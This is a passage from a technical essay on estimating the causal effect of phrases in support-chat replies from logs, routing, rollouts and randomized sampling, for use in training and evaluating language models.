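A more basic problem is that the published algorithm does not use each pair's own confounder value. It attaches values drawn from the full list to every pair and keeps the same winner. At the support desk, the company would train on each random pair twice, once with "easy" added to the text and once with "hard". Both copies have the same winner, so the phrase would get a weight of 1.30 under either tag. Backdoor adjustment requires the company to learn what happens in each type of chat separately, using only chats of that type. The gains may therefore come from something else, such as training on each pair with several versions of the prompt.

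### Which variables to adjust for

Le and colleagues' rule for choosing confounders is sound. They include variables that affect the prompts, the replies and the labels, and exclude any that the reply may have changed. For an agent's first reply, a company can adjust for the product, the waiting time, the customer's earlier contacts, the agent's identity and whatever the customer has written so far. It should leave out the length of the chat, the customer's later mood and whether the chat was passed to a supervisor. Later replies need the g-formula or a separate comparison for each message, because some confounders, such as the customer's mood, change during the chat.

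A variable's name does not always show when it was recorded. Agents often fill in fields such as "difficulty" after a chat ends, when they already know how it went. Suppose the support desk's agents mark half of the unresolved easy chats as hard.

| | With the phrase | Of these, resolved | Without it | Of these, resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked easy (570) | 456 | 432 (94.7%) | 114 | 108 (94.7%) |
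| Marked hard (430) | 124 | 40 (32.3%) | 306 | 120 (39.2%) |

The phrase now appears to lower the resolution rate by 7 points in the chats marked hard and by 3 points overall, although it still has no effect. The failures that moved into the second row mostly contain the phrase, because those chats were actually easy.

Adjusting for more variables isn't always better, even among those fixed in advance. For example, one team's template might contain the phrase, while all teams get the same kinds of customers and do equally good work. The team then predicts whether the phrase appears but not the outcome, so adjusting for team would weaken overlap without removing any confounding.

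### The opening message as a stand-in for difficulty

Few logs contain a reliable measure of difficulty taken before the agent's first reply. But the customer's opening message usually describes the problem, and the agent can't have influenced that message. A company could train a classifier to estimate difficulty from it and adjust for the estimate.

The classifier has to be very accurate. Suppose the support desk's classifier correctly identifies 80% of easy chats and 80% of hard ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to the phrase. Adjusting for its estimates reduces the false effect only from 27.1 to 19.4 points. Even with 95% accuracy, 6.8 points remain. Part of the effect remains because, among the chats the classifier labels easy, those without the phrase are still more likely to be hard.

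This calculation assumes that agents know the true difficulty. A human agent may see the customer's account history, recognize a known fault or hear from a colleague that a server is down. None of that is in the opening message. The message may also not show how patient the customer is, and one that says only "it doesn't work" reveals little about the problem or the customer.

An AI agent that sees only the opening message has no such outside knowledge, so adjusting for the message would be enough, even if the message predicted difficulty poorly. The company would do better to predict the phrase and the outcome directly from the message than to use the message only to estimate difficulty.

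Other choices in the log can depend on things outside the text. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026) points out that when users pick which AI model answers them, unobserved factors can affect both their choice and how they judge the reply. For systems that send each prompt to one of several models, *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) treats it as an open question whether adjusting for the prompt and logged context is enough.

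### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

A company can't test for every hidden confounder, but it can calculate how strong one would have to be to produce the effect it sees. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) does this with risk ratios, meaning one group's rate divided by another's. Two ratios describe a hidden cause:

- A is how many times more common the hidden cause is in chats with the phrase than in chats without it.
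- B is how many times more likely a chat is to succeed when the hidden cause is present.

Such a cause can create an apparent risk ratio of at most A × B / (A + B − 1). Setting A equal to B gives the E-value, the strength that both ratios need to reach for the hidden cause to explain away an observed risk ratio R:

E-value = R + √(R × (R − 1))

If the support desk had not recorded difficulty, it would calculate a risk ratio of 81.4% / 54.3% = 1.50 and an E-value of 2.36. Easy problems are 2.9 times as common in chats with the phrase, and success is 2.25 times as likely when the problem is easy. By the formula, a confounder with these two ratios can produce a risk ratio of up to 1.57. This is more than 1.50, so difficulty is strong enough to explain the whole effect, even though 2.25 is below the E-value, because 2.9 is far enough above it.

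The company can judge whether a hidden cause of that strength is plausible by comparing it with causes it has measured. For example, crisis-line texters with family problems were 1.24 times as likely to feel better afterwards as those who mentioned suicide. A hidden cause with that effect on the outcome could not produce a risk ratio above 1.24, however unevenly it was distributed, because the limit is always below the smaller of A and B.

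The E-value depends on whether the support desk counts successes or failures. If it counts failures, chats without the phrase fail 2.46 times as often as chats with it, and the E-value rises from 2.36 to 4.35. The higher value doesn't necessarily mean the result is more robust, because the required strength now refers to a confounder's effect on failure, and difficulty makes failure 6 times as likely. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that this approach works best for binary outcomes on the risk-ratio scale, so customer ratings on a five-point scale would need another method.

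Small effects are nearly impossible to defend this way. *Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) gives an E-value of 1.43 for a risk ratio of 1.1. A greeting that raises resolution from 60% to 62% has an E-value of 1.22, so a weak hidden cause could account for the whole difference, however large the log. Most single phrases probably have effects of about this size, if any. An effect with a low E-value may still be real, but the log can't establish it without strong outside reasons to rule out hidden causes.

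### Testing a phrase on something it cannot affect

A negative control is an outcome that the phrase could not have changed. If the phrase still predicts it after adjustment, something other than the phrase's effect must connect them. One possible negative control is whether the customer's previous chat ended in success.

Suppose the previous chat succeeded for 70% of the support desk's customers with easy problems and 50% of those with hard ones, because hard problems tend to recur. Customers who hear the phrase today are then 10.8 points more likely to have had a successful chat last time. Among chats of equal difficulty, this gap is zero. Adjusting for the difficulty labels from the classifier that was right for 80% of opening messages leaves a gap of 7.8 points, from which the company could tell that its adjustment is inadequate.

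Loghmani uses similar reasoning about Academia Stack Exchange, where answers posted on Mondays score higher than those posted on Fridays. The difference more likely reflects how many people visit the site than how good the answers are. Question scores follow a similar weekly pattern, which better answers are unlikely to explain, and they rise and fall with the number of views. This evidence is only suggestive, because people might write better questions as well as better answers on Mondays.

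The size of the gap found by a failed test does not show how much bias remains in the main result. At the support desk, the gap in past success is 7.8 points, but the false effect on current success is 19.4 points, because difficulty affects the current chat more than the previous one. To convert one figure into the other, a company would need to know how strongly the hidden cause affects each outcome.

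The test can detect only hidden causes that also affect the control. A customer's bad mood today may be unrelated to how last month's chat went. If agents avoid a phrase when customers are in a bad mood, the company could find no link between the phrase and past success and still have a badly confounded estimate. A small log can also pass the test by chance, so the company should check that the confidence interval excludes gaps large enough to matter.

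Agents write "Glad that's sorted" after fixing a problem, and the fix is a hidden cause strong enough to explain the phrase's entire apparent effect on resolution. The phrase would still do well on both tests. After adjustment for difficulty, it has no link with the customer's previous chat. It also appears to raise the resolution rate from 32% to 97%, which gives an E-value of 5.5, far above that of any realistic greeting.

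## Using chance in routing and rollouts

Adjustment removes only the confounding from variables that the log records. A company can sometimes do without records of the confounders if something close to chance determined what each customer heard, such as which agent was free or which month an agent received a new tool. An instrument is a source of such variation that affects the outcome only by changing what agents say.

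### The free agent as a coin flip

In 1932, criminologists in New Jersey compared judges who received their cases at random. The most severe judge imprisoned 57.7% of convicted defendants and the most lenient 33.6%. Because similar defendants get different sentences depending on who hears the case, researchers can measure the effects of prison by comparing what later happens to each judge's defendants. Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie (2025), in *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics*, count at least 136 studies that use such differences to measure the effects of decisions about prison, patents, foster care and other matters.

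A support desk that sends each chat to whichever agent is free creates similar variation. Suppose agent A says a phrase in 70% of her chats and resolves 78% of them, while agent B says it in 20% of his and resolves 68%. Let p_A and p_B be the shares of chats with the phrase, and assume for now that the phrase adds the same amount β to the chance of resolution in every chat. Then

E[Y | A] = E[Y(0) | A] + β × p_A

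and the same holds for B. Random routing gives both agents the same mix of customers. The exclusion condition says that the choice of agent affects the outcome only through the phrase, so a customer who didn't hear it would do equally well with either agent. Together, these two conditions make E[Y(0)] the same for A and B, and it cancels when we subtract one equation from the other:

β = (E[Y | A] − E[Y | B]) / (p_A − p_B) = (78 − 68) / (0.70 − 0.20) = 20 points

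Out of every 100 chats, A says the phrase in 50 more than B does and resolves 10 more. If the phrase is the only reason A resolves more, A resolves one extra chat for every five in which it adds the phrase. The calculation doesn't use difficulty, mood or patience, so the log doesn't have to record them.

The company can partly check whether routing is random by comparing what it knew beforehand about each agent's customers, such as their opening messages and earlier contacts. If agents choose their shifts, the company should compare agents only within the same shift, as Zhang and colleagues did at Crisis Text Line.

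If the phrase helps some customers more than others, the ratio gives its average effect in chats where the choice of agent determines whether the customer hears it. This also requires monotonicity, meaning that B never says the phrase in a chat where A would leave it out. Suppose that only A would say it in 60% of chats and only B in 10%, and that it adds 5 points in the first group and 40 in the second. A gains 3 points over B from the first group and loses 4 from the second, so the estimate is −1 / 0.5 = −2 points, even though the phrase helps in both groups.

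*Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) discusses this risk and cites evidence that judges on panels often rank cases differently, but not enough to bias the estimates much. Support agents choose phrases for more varied reasons than judges make sentencing decisions, so this evidence may not apply to them.

### Everything else an agent does

The exclusion condition is a much bigger problem, because support agents spend most of their time giving advice. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues consider the condition reasonable for patent examiners, who grant or refuse patents, unless the examiners also do things like advise applicants.

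Suppose A is also better at diagnosing faults, and would resolve 6 points more than B if neither used the phrase. The phrase then accounts for only 4 of the 10 points between them, and its true effect is 4 / 0.5 = 8 points. If d_A and d_B are what each agent adds by other means,

estimate = β + (d_A − d_B) / (p_A − p_B)

The division turns a 6-point difference in skill into a 12-point error. If the agents' use of the phrase had differed by only 10 percentage points, the error would have been 60 points.

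The method can therefore produce a larger error than a simple comparison of chats. At the second hypothetical support desk, the simple comparison wrongly credited a useless phrase with 12.6 points. The method divides the gap in resolution between skilled and other agents by the gap in their use of the phrase, which credits the phrase with 25 / 0.5 = 50 points.

Zhang and colleagues describe the counselor, within a shift, as a valid instrument for the kind of conversation a texter receives. This claim is weaker than saying the counselor is a valid instrument for one phrase, because the kind of conversation includes everything the counselor does.

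A company can sometimes detect the problem by comparing agents who use the phrase equally often. If a third agent also says it in 70% of chats but resolves only 71%, the 7-point gap between this agent and A can't come from how often they say it. Either they differ in something else or they say it in different chats. Equal resolution rates wouldn't establish exclusion, though, because both agents could still differ from everyone else in skill.

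### Many agents

With many agents, differences in skill might average out. Kolesár, Chetty and colleagues (2011) show in *Identification and Inference with Many Invalid Instruments* that the estimate can still be valid when judges or agents affect outcomes directly, as long as these direct effects are uncorrelated with how often each one uses the treatment. Suppose two agents say the phrase in 20% of chats and resolve 65% and 71% of their chats, while two others say it in 70% and resolve 69% and 75%. Each pair has one stronger and one weaker agent. The pairs average 68% and 72%, and dividing this 4-point difference by the 0.5 difference in phrase use gives the correct estimate of 8 points.

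Chyn and colleagues call this condition average exclusion and consider it a strong one. It seems especially doubtful for phrases, because good agents share habits and managers may teach a phrase along with better ways of working. Chyn and colleagues suggest checking whether the treatment is correlated with the decision-makers' other actions. A support desk could check whether agents who say the phrase more also ask more questions or send more links. It could also estimate the effects of several habits at once, if each has a constant effect and enough agents have different combinations of them. But it can't check or include skills it doesn't measure, such as knowing which fix to try first.

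Other methods allow some instruments to be invalid. The method in *Valid Causal Inference with (Some) Invalid Instruments* (Hartford, Veitch and colleagues, 2021) works if most of the candidate instruments are valid. *Identification and Robust Inference for Multiple Treatments with Possibly Invalid Instruments* (2026) requires the true effects to be consistent with more instruments than any other set of effects is. It argues that a wrong set will seldom be consistent with the most instruments, because invalid instruments would have to agree on it by coincidence.

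Agents are poor candidates for either method because a large group of them would have to be equally skilled apart from the phrase. Agents who learned from the same manager may also share both a phrase and a level of skill, which could lead them to agree on a wrong answer.

Having many agents also causes a statistical problem, even if exclusion holds. The company has to estimate how often each agent says the phrase, and that estimate includes the chat under study. If each agent had only one chat, an agent's rate would just be whether that chat contains the phrase, and the method would become the simple comparison it was meant to replace.

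With more chats per agent, roughly 1/F of the original bias remains, where F measures how well the agents' identities predict the phrase. If F were 5 at a desk where the simple comparison was wrong by 27 points, an error of about 5 points would remain. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues recommend an estimator called UJIVE, which leaves each chat out when calculating its own agent's rate. Zhang and colleagues follow similar logic when they use separate conversations to measure behavior and outcomes.

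### Changes within one agent

Comparing an agent with herself removes lasting differences in skill. If A started saying the phrase in June, the company could compare her results in May and July. But agents also improve with practice. At the software company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied, agents who never received the AI assistant resolved about 1.8 problems an hour when they started and about 2.5 after eight to ten months. Any phrase they picked up in that time would seem to have helped, even if it had no effect.

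Difference-in-differences subtracts the improvement that would have happened anyway, using agents who didn't change. Suppose A goes from 2.0 to 2.5 problems an hour after adopting the phrase, and over the same months a colleague who doesn't adopt it goes from 1.7 to 1.9. The estimate is

(2.5 − 2.0) − (1.9 − 1.7) = 0.3 problems an hour

The two agents can start at different levels, but the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that A would have improved by the same 0.2 as her colleague if she hadn't adopted the phrase. That assumption fails if she picked up the phrase on a training course that also taught her to diagnose faults, or if she tried it during a bad month and would have recovered anyway. An agent usually has a reason for changing, so a change she didn't choose is better evidence.

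### The rollout in "Generative AI at Work"

The software company's rollout came closer to this. Agents could use the assistant only after a three-hour online session, and just two employees of the AI firm taught the sessions. The company had also bought a limited number of licenses. Managers sent members of the same team to different sessions so that customers wouldn't face long waits. On the average team, the share of agents with access rose from 5% in October 2020 to about 70% in January 2021.

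The data cover 3 million chats by 5,172 agents, of whom 1,636 gained access. Those who gained access were already better beforehand, resolving 2.0 problems an hour compared with 1.7 for agents who never got it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore used this regression:

y_it = δ_t + α_i + β × AI_it + γ × X_it + ε_it

Here y_it is the performance of agent i in month t, and AI_it is 1 once that agent has access. δ_t accounts for anything that affects everyone in a month, such as tax season, and α_i accounts for each agent's lasting skill. X_it is time in the job, and ε_it is everything else. With controls for only month and location, access appeared to increase the number of problems resolved per hour by 0.47. The estimate fell to 0.30 after adding controls for the individual agent and time in the job.

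| Measure | Average before access | Effect of access |
|---|---|---|
| Problems resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 (15.2%) |
| Minutes per chat | 43 | −3.7 |
| Chats per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 points, not significant |
| Net promoter score | 80% | −0.12 points, negligible |

Agents mostly became faster. Resolution and customer satisfaction, the outcomes that a warm greeting would be most likely to improve, hardly changed.

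The benefits also went mainly to less skilled agents. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more problems an hour, while the most skilled fifth showed no increase. The best agents' resolution rates and satisfaction scores fell by a small but statistically significant amount. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the suggestions may have distracted these agents, or led them to send an adequate reply instead of writing a better one.

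When agents gain access on staggered dates, the standard regression can misestimate the effect, because it also compares agents who have just gained access with agents who already had it. If a later agent gains 0.3 problems an hour in her first month of access, while an earlier agent's benefit grows by another 0.2, that comparison gives an effect of only 0.1. Estimators that avoid such comparisons mostly gave larger effects.

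Managers also decided who got access first, and may have favored agents who were about to improve. To address this, the researchers used the date when the first person on an agent's team got access as an instrument for the agent's own access date. The estimated effect rose to 0.55 problems an hour, mainly because the estimated improvement in resolution rates was larger. This method requires a team's starting date to affect an agent only through her own access, so it would fail if colleagues passed on what they had learned from the tool.

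### The pilot and the outages

The company had also run a small randomized trial in August 2020, with about 50 agents. The researchers could not tell who had been in the control group, so they compared the 22 agents who had access with all colleagues who did not yet have it. The effects were similar in size to those of the full rollout. This supports the main result, but without the original control group, the comparison again depends on parallel trends.

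During outages, agents had to work without the assistant's suggestions, which showed whether they had learned from it. On September 10, 2020, for example, an engineer's load test crashed the system, and the share of chats without any suggestions rose from the usual 30–40% to almost 100%. Agents who had gained access a month before an outage handled chats during it barely faster than they had before getting the tool. After three months of access, agents were faster even without suggestions, but only if they had followed the suggestions closely from the start.

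These estimates are noisy, and outages may coincide with unusual chats. If the estimates are right, access to the tool changed how agents worked even in chats where it displayed nothing.

### What the effect of access includes

The effect of access combines the effects of the suggested replies, the links to technical documents and the three-hour session. There could therefore be a 15% gain whether the greetings save time, make no difference, or waste a little time that the links more than make up for.

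Some results suggest that technical information mattered. Access shortened chats about the most common problems by about 10%, and chats about moderately rare ones by 14%. Agents already knew how to reset a password, but may have needed help to find the right document for an unusual tax question. A good greeting should help with both kinds of chat. Still, greetings could have contributed to the 10% reduction in the length of common chats.

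Using access as an instrument for following the suggestions requires access to have no effect when an agent ignores one. Agents followed 38% of suggestions on average, but dividing the gain by 0.38 would give the effect of following them all only if that assumption held. The links could help an agent who ignores the suggestion, and the outages suggest that agents also carried over what they had learned from earlier chats. The fifth of agents who followed the fewest suggestions still gained 10%, compared with close to 25% for those who followed the most. This difference may reflect the kind of agent who follows suggestions, rather than the effect of following them.

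The rollout also adds a confounder to the log. After gaining access, less skilled agents wrote more like highly skilled ones, though Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive because the topics of chats may also have changed. If the company trained its next model on chats from before and after the rollout, phrases the assistant often suggests would appear mostly in chats where the agent also had the assistant's links. Labels based on handling time would then favor those phrases because of time the links saved.

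### Scripts changed on a set date

Changing a single line of a script can isolate a phrase's effect much better. Suppose one office adds the phrase to its script on March 1. Its agents' use of the phrase rises from 20% to 70%, and its resolution rate rises from 70% to 75%. A second office keeps its old script, and its agents use the phrase as often as before. Its resolution rate rises from 70% to 71%. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of 4 points for the new script. Dividing that by 0.5, the 50-point rise in use, gives an effect of 8 points for the phrase.

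This combines this section's two methods, with the script as the instrument, and it needs the assumptions of both. The offices must have been on parallel trends, and the new script must affect customers only through the phrase. The second condition is easier to meet than it was for agents, because the company knows what it changed. It still fails if managers introduced the script at a meeting where they also told everyone to be more patient. With only two offices, a server fault in one could produce the whole 4 points, so the company would need to change the script in several offices on different dates.

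### Switching the model

AI agents also change on set dates, when a company replaces one model with another. In Fresh and Shin's terms, the replacement changes the whole policy that governs the replies, rather than an opening message.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), which asked five chatbots for their judgments twice a day, covered a period that included one such switch. On September 27, 2026, Mistral's chatbot moved to a new version. Its comments on presidential actions almost tripled in length, and its judgments became more cautious. If users' ratings had changed that week, nobody could have told whether the length or the caution was responsible.

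Companies that use another firm's model may not know when it has changed. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) repeated a published test of ChatGPT-5 less than two months later, through the same API, and found the opposite behavior. Results for the older ChatGPT-4o had stayed about the same.

Switching models can also change what customers write. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) followed 246 users who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Their phrasing of requests had become fixed, but they began to vary it again with the new model. These users chose when to move, so a comparison of their conversations before and after would mix the effect of the model with their reasons for trying it.

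Running both models at the same time keeps changes that affect everyone from biasing the comparison. *CARE* (2026) compares each version of a customer-service model, which handles complaints such as late deliveries, only with the existing model in the same period, because the mix of customers and the surrounding software kept changing. In one period, the new model's satisfaction score was 4.33 points higher for late deliveries and 3.29 points lower for refunds and compensation, though both figures are based on few ratings.

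A team launching a new system gradually can also choose at random who gets it first. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) reports such a launch of a conversational assistant, with 1,346 users on the new version and 1,328 on the old. The share of replies that offered to connect the user to a human fell from 9.56% to 2.49%, but the rate at which users reached a human fell only from 8.56% to 8.20%. This comparison can't isolate the effect of making fewer offers, because the new assistant differed in other ways too, and any that sent more people to humans could have hidden that effect.

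## Randomised replies combined with large logs

Routing and rollouts mostly vary who answers a customer or which tools they use, so they can rarely isolate the effect of particular words. A company whose agent is an AI model can randomize the words. It may already be doing so unintentionally, because language model output is usually partly random.

### Sampling as an experiment

A language model writes a reply one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a random number generator picks one. If x is everything the model received as input and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of reply y, the probability of the whole reply is

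π₀(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

A reply's propensity is the probability that the model gives that reply to a particular input. The company can store it when the model replies, or recompute it later by running the same model on the same input. It has no comparable probability for replies written by human agents.

If the log contains all of x, only the random number generator determines which reply a customer with that input gets, so the assumption of no unmeasured confounding holds by construction.

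Suppose an AI agent takes over the first hypothetical support desk and uses the phrase as often as the human agents did, in 80% of easy chats and 25% of hard ones, but the log no longer records difficulty. The company can estimate each propensity to within about 3 percentage points by rerunning the model 200 times on each stored input and counting how often the phrase appears. Weighting chats by these propensities gives a resolution rate of about 70% both with and without the phrase, as weighting by recorded difficulty did. Nobody has to define difficulty, because the model's probabilities reflect whatever in the input led it to use the phrase.

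The result is still the phrase's natural effect, which includes the effects of whatever else those replies tend to contain.

### When the sampling stops being random

The most likely failure is that the log omits an input the model received, such as the customer's account status, a retrieved help page or a note from an earlier chat. If the model writes more cheerful replies to customers whose accounts are in good order, and those customers are easier to help, the confounding is the same as with a human agent.

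The company also has to know how it turned the model's probabilities into a reply. Temperature, for example, is a setting that controls how strongly the model favors likely tokens. Halving it from 1 to 0.5 changes the probabilities of two tokens from 80% and 20% to 94% and 6%. If the company sampled replies at 0.5 but recomputed the propensities at 1, it would give the rarer token a weight of 5 instead of 17. Sending only the highest-scoring of several drafts also changes the propensities. In an earlier example, it raised a phrase's share from 58% to 97%.

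Pooling logs from several models also brings back confounding if users choose which model they use, even though each model samples its replies randomly.

Sampling also reveals little when a model nearly always writes the same thing. If it uses a phrase with a probability of 99.9%, a log of 1,000 chats will contain about one without it, and that chat will have a weight of 1,000. Reward training pushes models towards this kind of repetition. With a weak penalty, the false reward at the first support desk raised the phrase's share to 99.6%, so the next 1,000 chats would include only about four without it, leaving the company little evidence with which to discover its mistake.

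### The weight of a whole reply

A company often wants to know how a new model would perform before using it. It can estimate this from the old model's log by weighting each logged reply by its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one. This is called importance weighting.

The ratios multiply across tokens, which makes the weights unstable. A 100-token reply has a weight of 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, if the new model makes each token 1.05 times as likely, and about 0.006 if it makes each token 0.95 times as likely.

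Most replies have some ratios above 1 and others below. Suppose each ratio is equally likely to be 1 + d or 1 − d, independently of the others. The estimate is then as precise as one from a smaller, unweighted log of N/(1 + d²)ᵀ replies, where N is the number of logged replies and T is the number of tokens in each. The table shows the size of this smaller log when N is 100,000.

| Ratio for each token | Replies of 100 tokens | Replies of 300 tokens |
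|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or 1.05 | 78,000 | 47,000 |
| 0.9 or 1.1 | 37,000 | 5,100 |
| 0.8 or 1.2 | 2,000 | fewer than 1 |

The log is therefore useful for judging small changes to the model but nearly useless for large ones. Capping the largest weights makes the estimate more stable but biased.

Randomization can avoid the problem. The company could have the model write four drafts, store them all and send one at random. Each draft then has a propensity of 1/4, however long it is, so no weight exceeds 4. To evaluate a reward model, the company looks at the chats in which the customer received the draft that the reward model scores highest, which would be about 25,000 out of 100,000. This tests how well the reward model chooses among the old model's drafts, but it can't show how customers would react to text that the old model would never write.

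### Causal preference optimization

In their 2024 paper on optimizing language models for human preferences, Lin and colleagues turned importance weighting into a training method they call causal preference optimization. It relies on random assignment of texts and uses direct outcome data, in which each example pairs a text with a number that measures the reader's response.

The quantity to maximize is the value of a model, meaning the average outcome if the model wrote every text. Leaving out the context for simplicity, the value of a model π is

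V(π) = Σ π(y) · E[Y(y)], with the sum over all texts y.

The data contain each text y in proportion π₀(y) rather than π(y). Weighting each outcome by π(y)/π₀(y) corrects for this difference, so the average weighted outcome equals V(π) in expectation. This requires overlap, because weighting can't supply outcomes for texts that π might write but no reader received.

Suppose an AI agent opens 1,000 chats by sending either a summary of the problem, with a probability of 20%, or a greeting, with a probability of 80%. It resolves 160 of the 200 chats with a summary and 480 of the 800 with a greeting. A new model would send the summary 60% of the time. Its weights are 0.6/0.2 = 3 for summaries and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for greetings, so its estimated value is

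(3 × 160 + 0.5 × 480) / 1,000 = 72%

This is correct, since 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 60% is also 72%.

The doubly robust version adds a model g(y) that predicts the outcome of each text, and corrects its predictions in the same way as the earlier formula for a single phrase:

V(π) ≈ Σ π(y) g(y) + average of (π(y) / π₀(y)) × (Y − g(y))

A company could train g on its large, confounded log of human agents' chats. Suppose those agents used summaries only for hard problems, so g predicts that summaries resolve 50% of chats and greetings 75%. The predictions alone give the new model a value of 60%. But in the randomised log, summaries did 30 points better than predicted and greetings 15 points worse, and the weighted errors add 12 points. The estimate is again 72%, even though g ranks the two openings in the wrong order.

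This works for any g because the weighted average of g(y) over the logged texts equals, in expectation, its average over the new model's texts. The predictions added in the first term therefore cancel, on average, with those subtracted in the second. Lin and colleagues prove that a confounded outcome model does not bias the estimate if the randomization is known. It does affect precision, as the table shows for the same 1,000 chats.

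| Outcome model | Average estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 3.2 points |
| Correct predictions | 72% | 1.8 points |
| Confounded predictions | 72% | 2.2 points |
| Correct predictions with the sign reversed | 72% | 5.6 points |

The confounded model still helps here because its predictions are closer to the outcomes than zero is. With the sign reversed, using the predictions is worse than using no predictions. Lin and colleagues derive a condition under which an outcome model reduces the variance. In their experiments, which include a test with negated outcomes, the doubly robust version held up under severe confounding.

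As with a single phrase, the protection disappears if the propensities are also wrong, for example because the agent actually chose summaries based on the customer's problem.

### Fine-tuning on A/B tests

Marketing teams have randomized text for years, mainly to choose email subject lines and headlines. Loghmani reports that Angelopoulos, Lee and Misra fine-tuned language models on the results of A/B tests, and that the resulting subject lines drew more clicks than those written by people.

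*Large Language Models for Social Networks* (2024) shows how such tests become preference labels. For each post on a social network, one group of users received an email with a subject line from a rule-based system, and another group received an email with a subject line from ChatGPT. The line with the higher click rate was labeled as preferred. Both lines described the same post, so the post's appeal could not favor either. A reward model trained on these pairs predicted the winner with at most 66.85% accuracy.

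Some of the remaining error may be due to chance. If two lines have true click rates of 5% and 6% and each goes to 1,000 users, the worse line will win about one test in six. These errors make it harder to learn which wording works, but they don't systematically favor any phrase, so running more tests reduces the problem.

A good reward model didn't guarantee a good generator. *Let AI Entertain You* (2023) describes a similar system in which the reward model preferred ChatGPT's subject line to the rule-based one in 44.58% of cases. It preferred the subject lines from a fine-tuned small version of GPT-3 in 84.29% of cases, but most of those lines were identical to the rule-based ones. The fine-tuned model's average score was only 0.4% higher than ChatGPT's, so the team used ordinary ChatGPT as the generator in its live tests.

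Fine-tuning on randomized results can also change a model's style too much. In *From What Works to Why It Works*, fine-tuning raised the share of generated headlines containing "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%, increased hyperbole and narrowed the vocabulary. *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (Sudhir, 2026) describes fine-tuning on A/B tests as the standard solution for marketing text and uses 150,817 headline packages from 32,487 Upworthy tests.

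A modest advantage would be enough to cause this increase. Going from 0.7% to 43.7% multiplies the odds of the word by 110. In the formula for reward training with a penalty strength of 0.1, that requires a score advantage of only 0.47, equivalent to winning about 62% of comparisons. The labels may have been right that "shocking" attracted clicks, but the tests measured its effect when other headlines seldom used it, and readers would probably tire of a word that appeared in nearly half of them. The proposed remedy is to give the model validated explanations of why content engages people, such as curiosity, along with the results.

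Researchers can also train a model on ordinary records and randomize only when they test it. Chicago Booth's *Is Email Marketing About to Be Automated?* describes experiments by Jean-Pierre Dubé and Ariel Xu at an online wine retailer. In one, a language model trained on the company's most successful emails from five years performed about as well as human writers, at far lower cost. Those emails may have succeeded because of the wines or the season, so the model may have learned to copy some features that had no effect. The experiment shows that the model's emails as a whole performed well, which is enough to decide whether to use the model.

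### What randomization costs

Detecting a small effect requires a large experiment. To detect an increase in the resolution rate from 60% to 62%, a company needs about 9,300 chats in each group, using a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Detecting an increase to 61% takes about 37,000 in each group. The experiment also leaves some customers with the worse reply. If that reply's resolution rate is two percentage points lower, about 186 of the 9,300 customers who receive it leave with a problem that the other reply would have solved.

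Differences in click rates are even harder to measure because most people don't click. Detecting an increase from 1% to 1.05% between two email titles takes about 640,000 recipients per title. *Using item recommendations and LLMs in marketing email titles* (2025) reports experiments on more than a million users of Mercari, an online marketplace. The results were encouraging but not definitive, and the team wanted to repeat the work with more statistical power.

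When an experiment compares two ways of writing, the smallest effect worth detecting depends on their costs. The AEA RCT Registry's *LLMs and e-mail marketing Follow-up Study* describes a plan to divide about 27,000 customers equally among emails written by people, emails written by a language model, and emails written by people who had seen the model's draft. The firm would prefer its human writers to the model only if the human writers' emails earned about $0.53 more per customer every two weeks.

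An adaptive experiment sends more people to whichever version is doing better, so fewer get the worse one. *LOLA* (2024) combines this with a language model's predictions of which headline will win. The predictions were informative but not good enough to replace testing. In simulations based on a large archive of A/B tests, the combination did better than either ordinary tests or adaptive experiments without the predictions. A company that reuses such data has to log how the propensities changed. Otherwise, it would credit a headline read mostly in the evening with the effects of evening readers' habits.

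### A log, an experiment and a replay

Since experiments are expensive and logs are cheap, companies would like to combine them. In *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, Jikai Jin and Vasilis Syrgkanis work out what each can be used for when users have chosen their own model.

Suppose half of a chatbot's users are easygoing and half are demanding. They can choose between a brief model and a thorough one. The thorough model is better for both groups, but 80% of easygoing users choose the brief one and 80% of demanding users choose the thorough one.

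| | Brief model | Thorough model |
|---|---|---|
| Positive ratings from easygoing users | 90% | 95% |
| Positive ratings from demanding users | 50% | 60% |
| Average if everyone used the model | 70% | 77.5% |
| Average in the log | 82% | 67% |

Ranking the models by their average outcomes in the log puts them in the wrong order. Comparing replies to the same request would not help, because the people who received the two kinds of reply would still differ. An experiment that assigned the models at random would give the correct averages.

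Jin and Syrgkanis use three sources of data: the large log, a small experiment that assigns models at random, and a replay that runs each model again on stored inputs. Let x be the context, a the model, m its reply and Y the outcome. They define r(x, m) as the average outcome in the experiment when a user in context x received reply m. Their theorem states that the value of model a in context x is

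q(x, a) = average of r(x, m) over the replies m that model a writes in context x

The replies come from replay and are scored using the experiment. Averaging q(x, a) over contexts gives the model's overall value, and this formula doesn't include the log.

The theorem covers only models that took part in the experiment, so a company could instead average each model's randomized ratings. But 20 ratings spread over 20 models is only about one per model. With a shared scoring rule, a rating of one model's reply also helps to evaluate similar replies from the others. The company can also use the rule to find which model is best for a particular kind of request.

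The theorem rests on five assumptions:

1. The experiment assigns models at random, so the choice is unrelated to anything hidden about the user.
2. Replay produces replies with the same probabilities as the live model, and only replies that could have occurred in the experiment. A help page that has changed since the original chat would break this.
3. The log, the experiment and later use measure the same outcome, and a given user in a given context reacts to a given reply in the same way in all three. Annoyance at losing the choice of model could break this.
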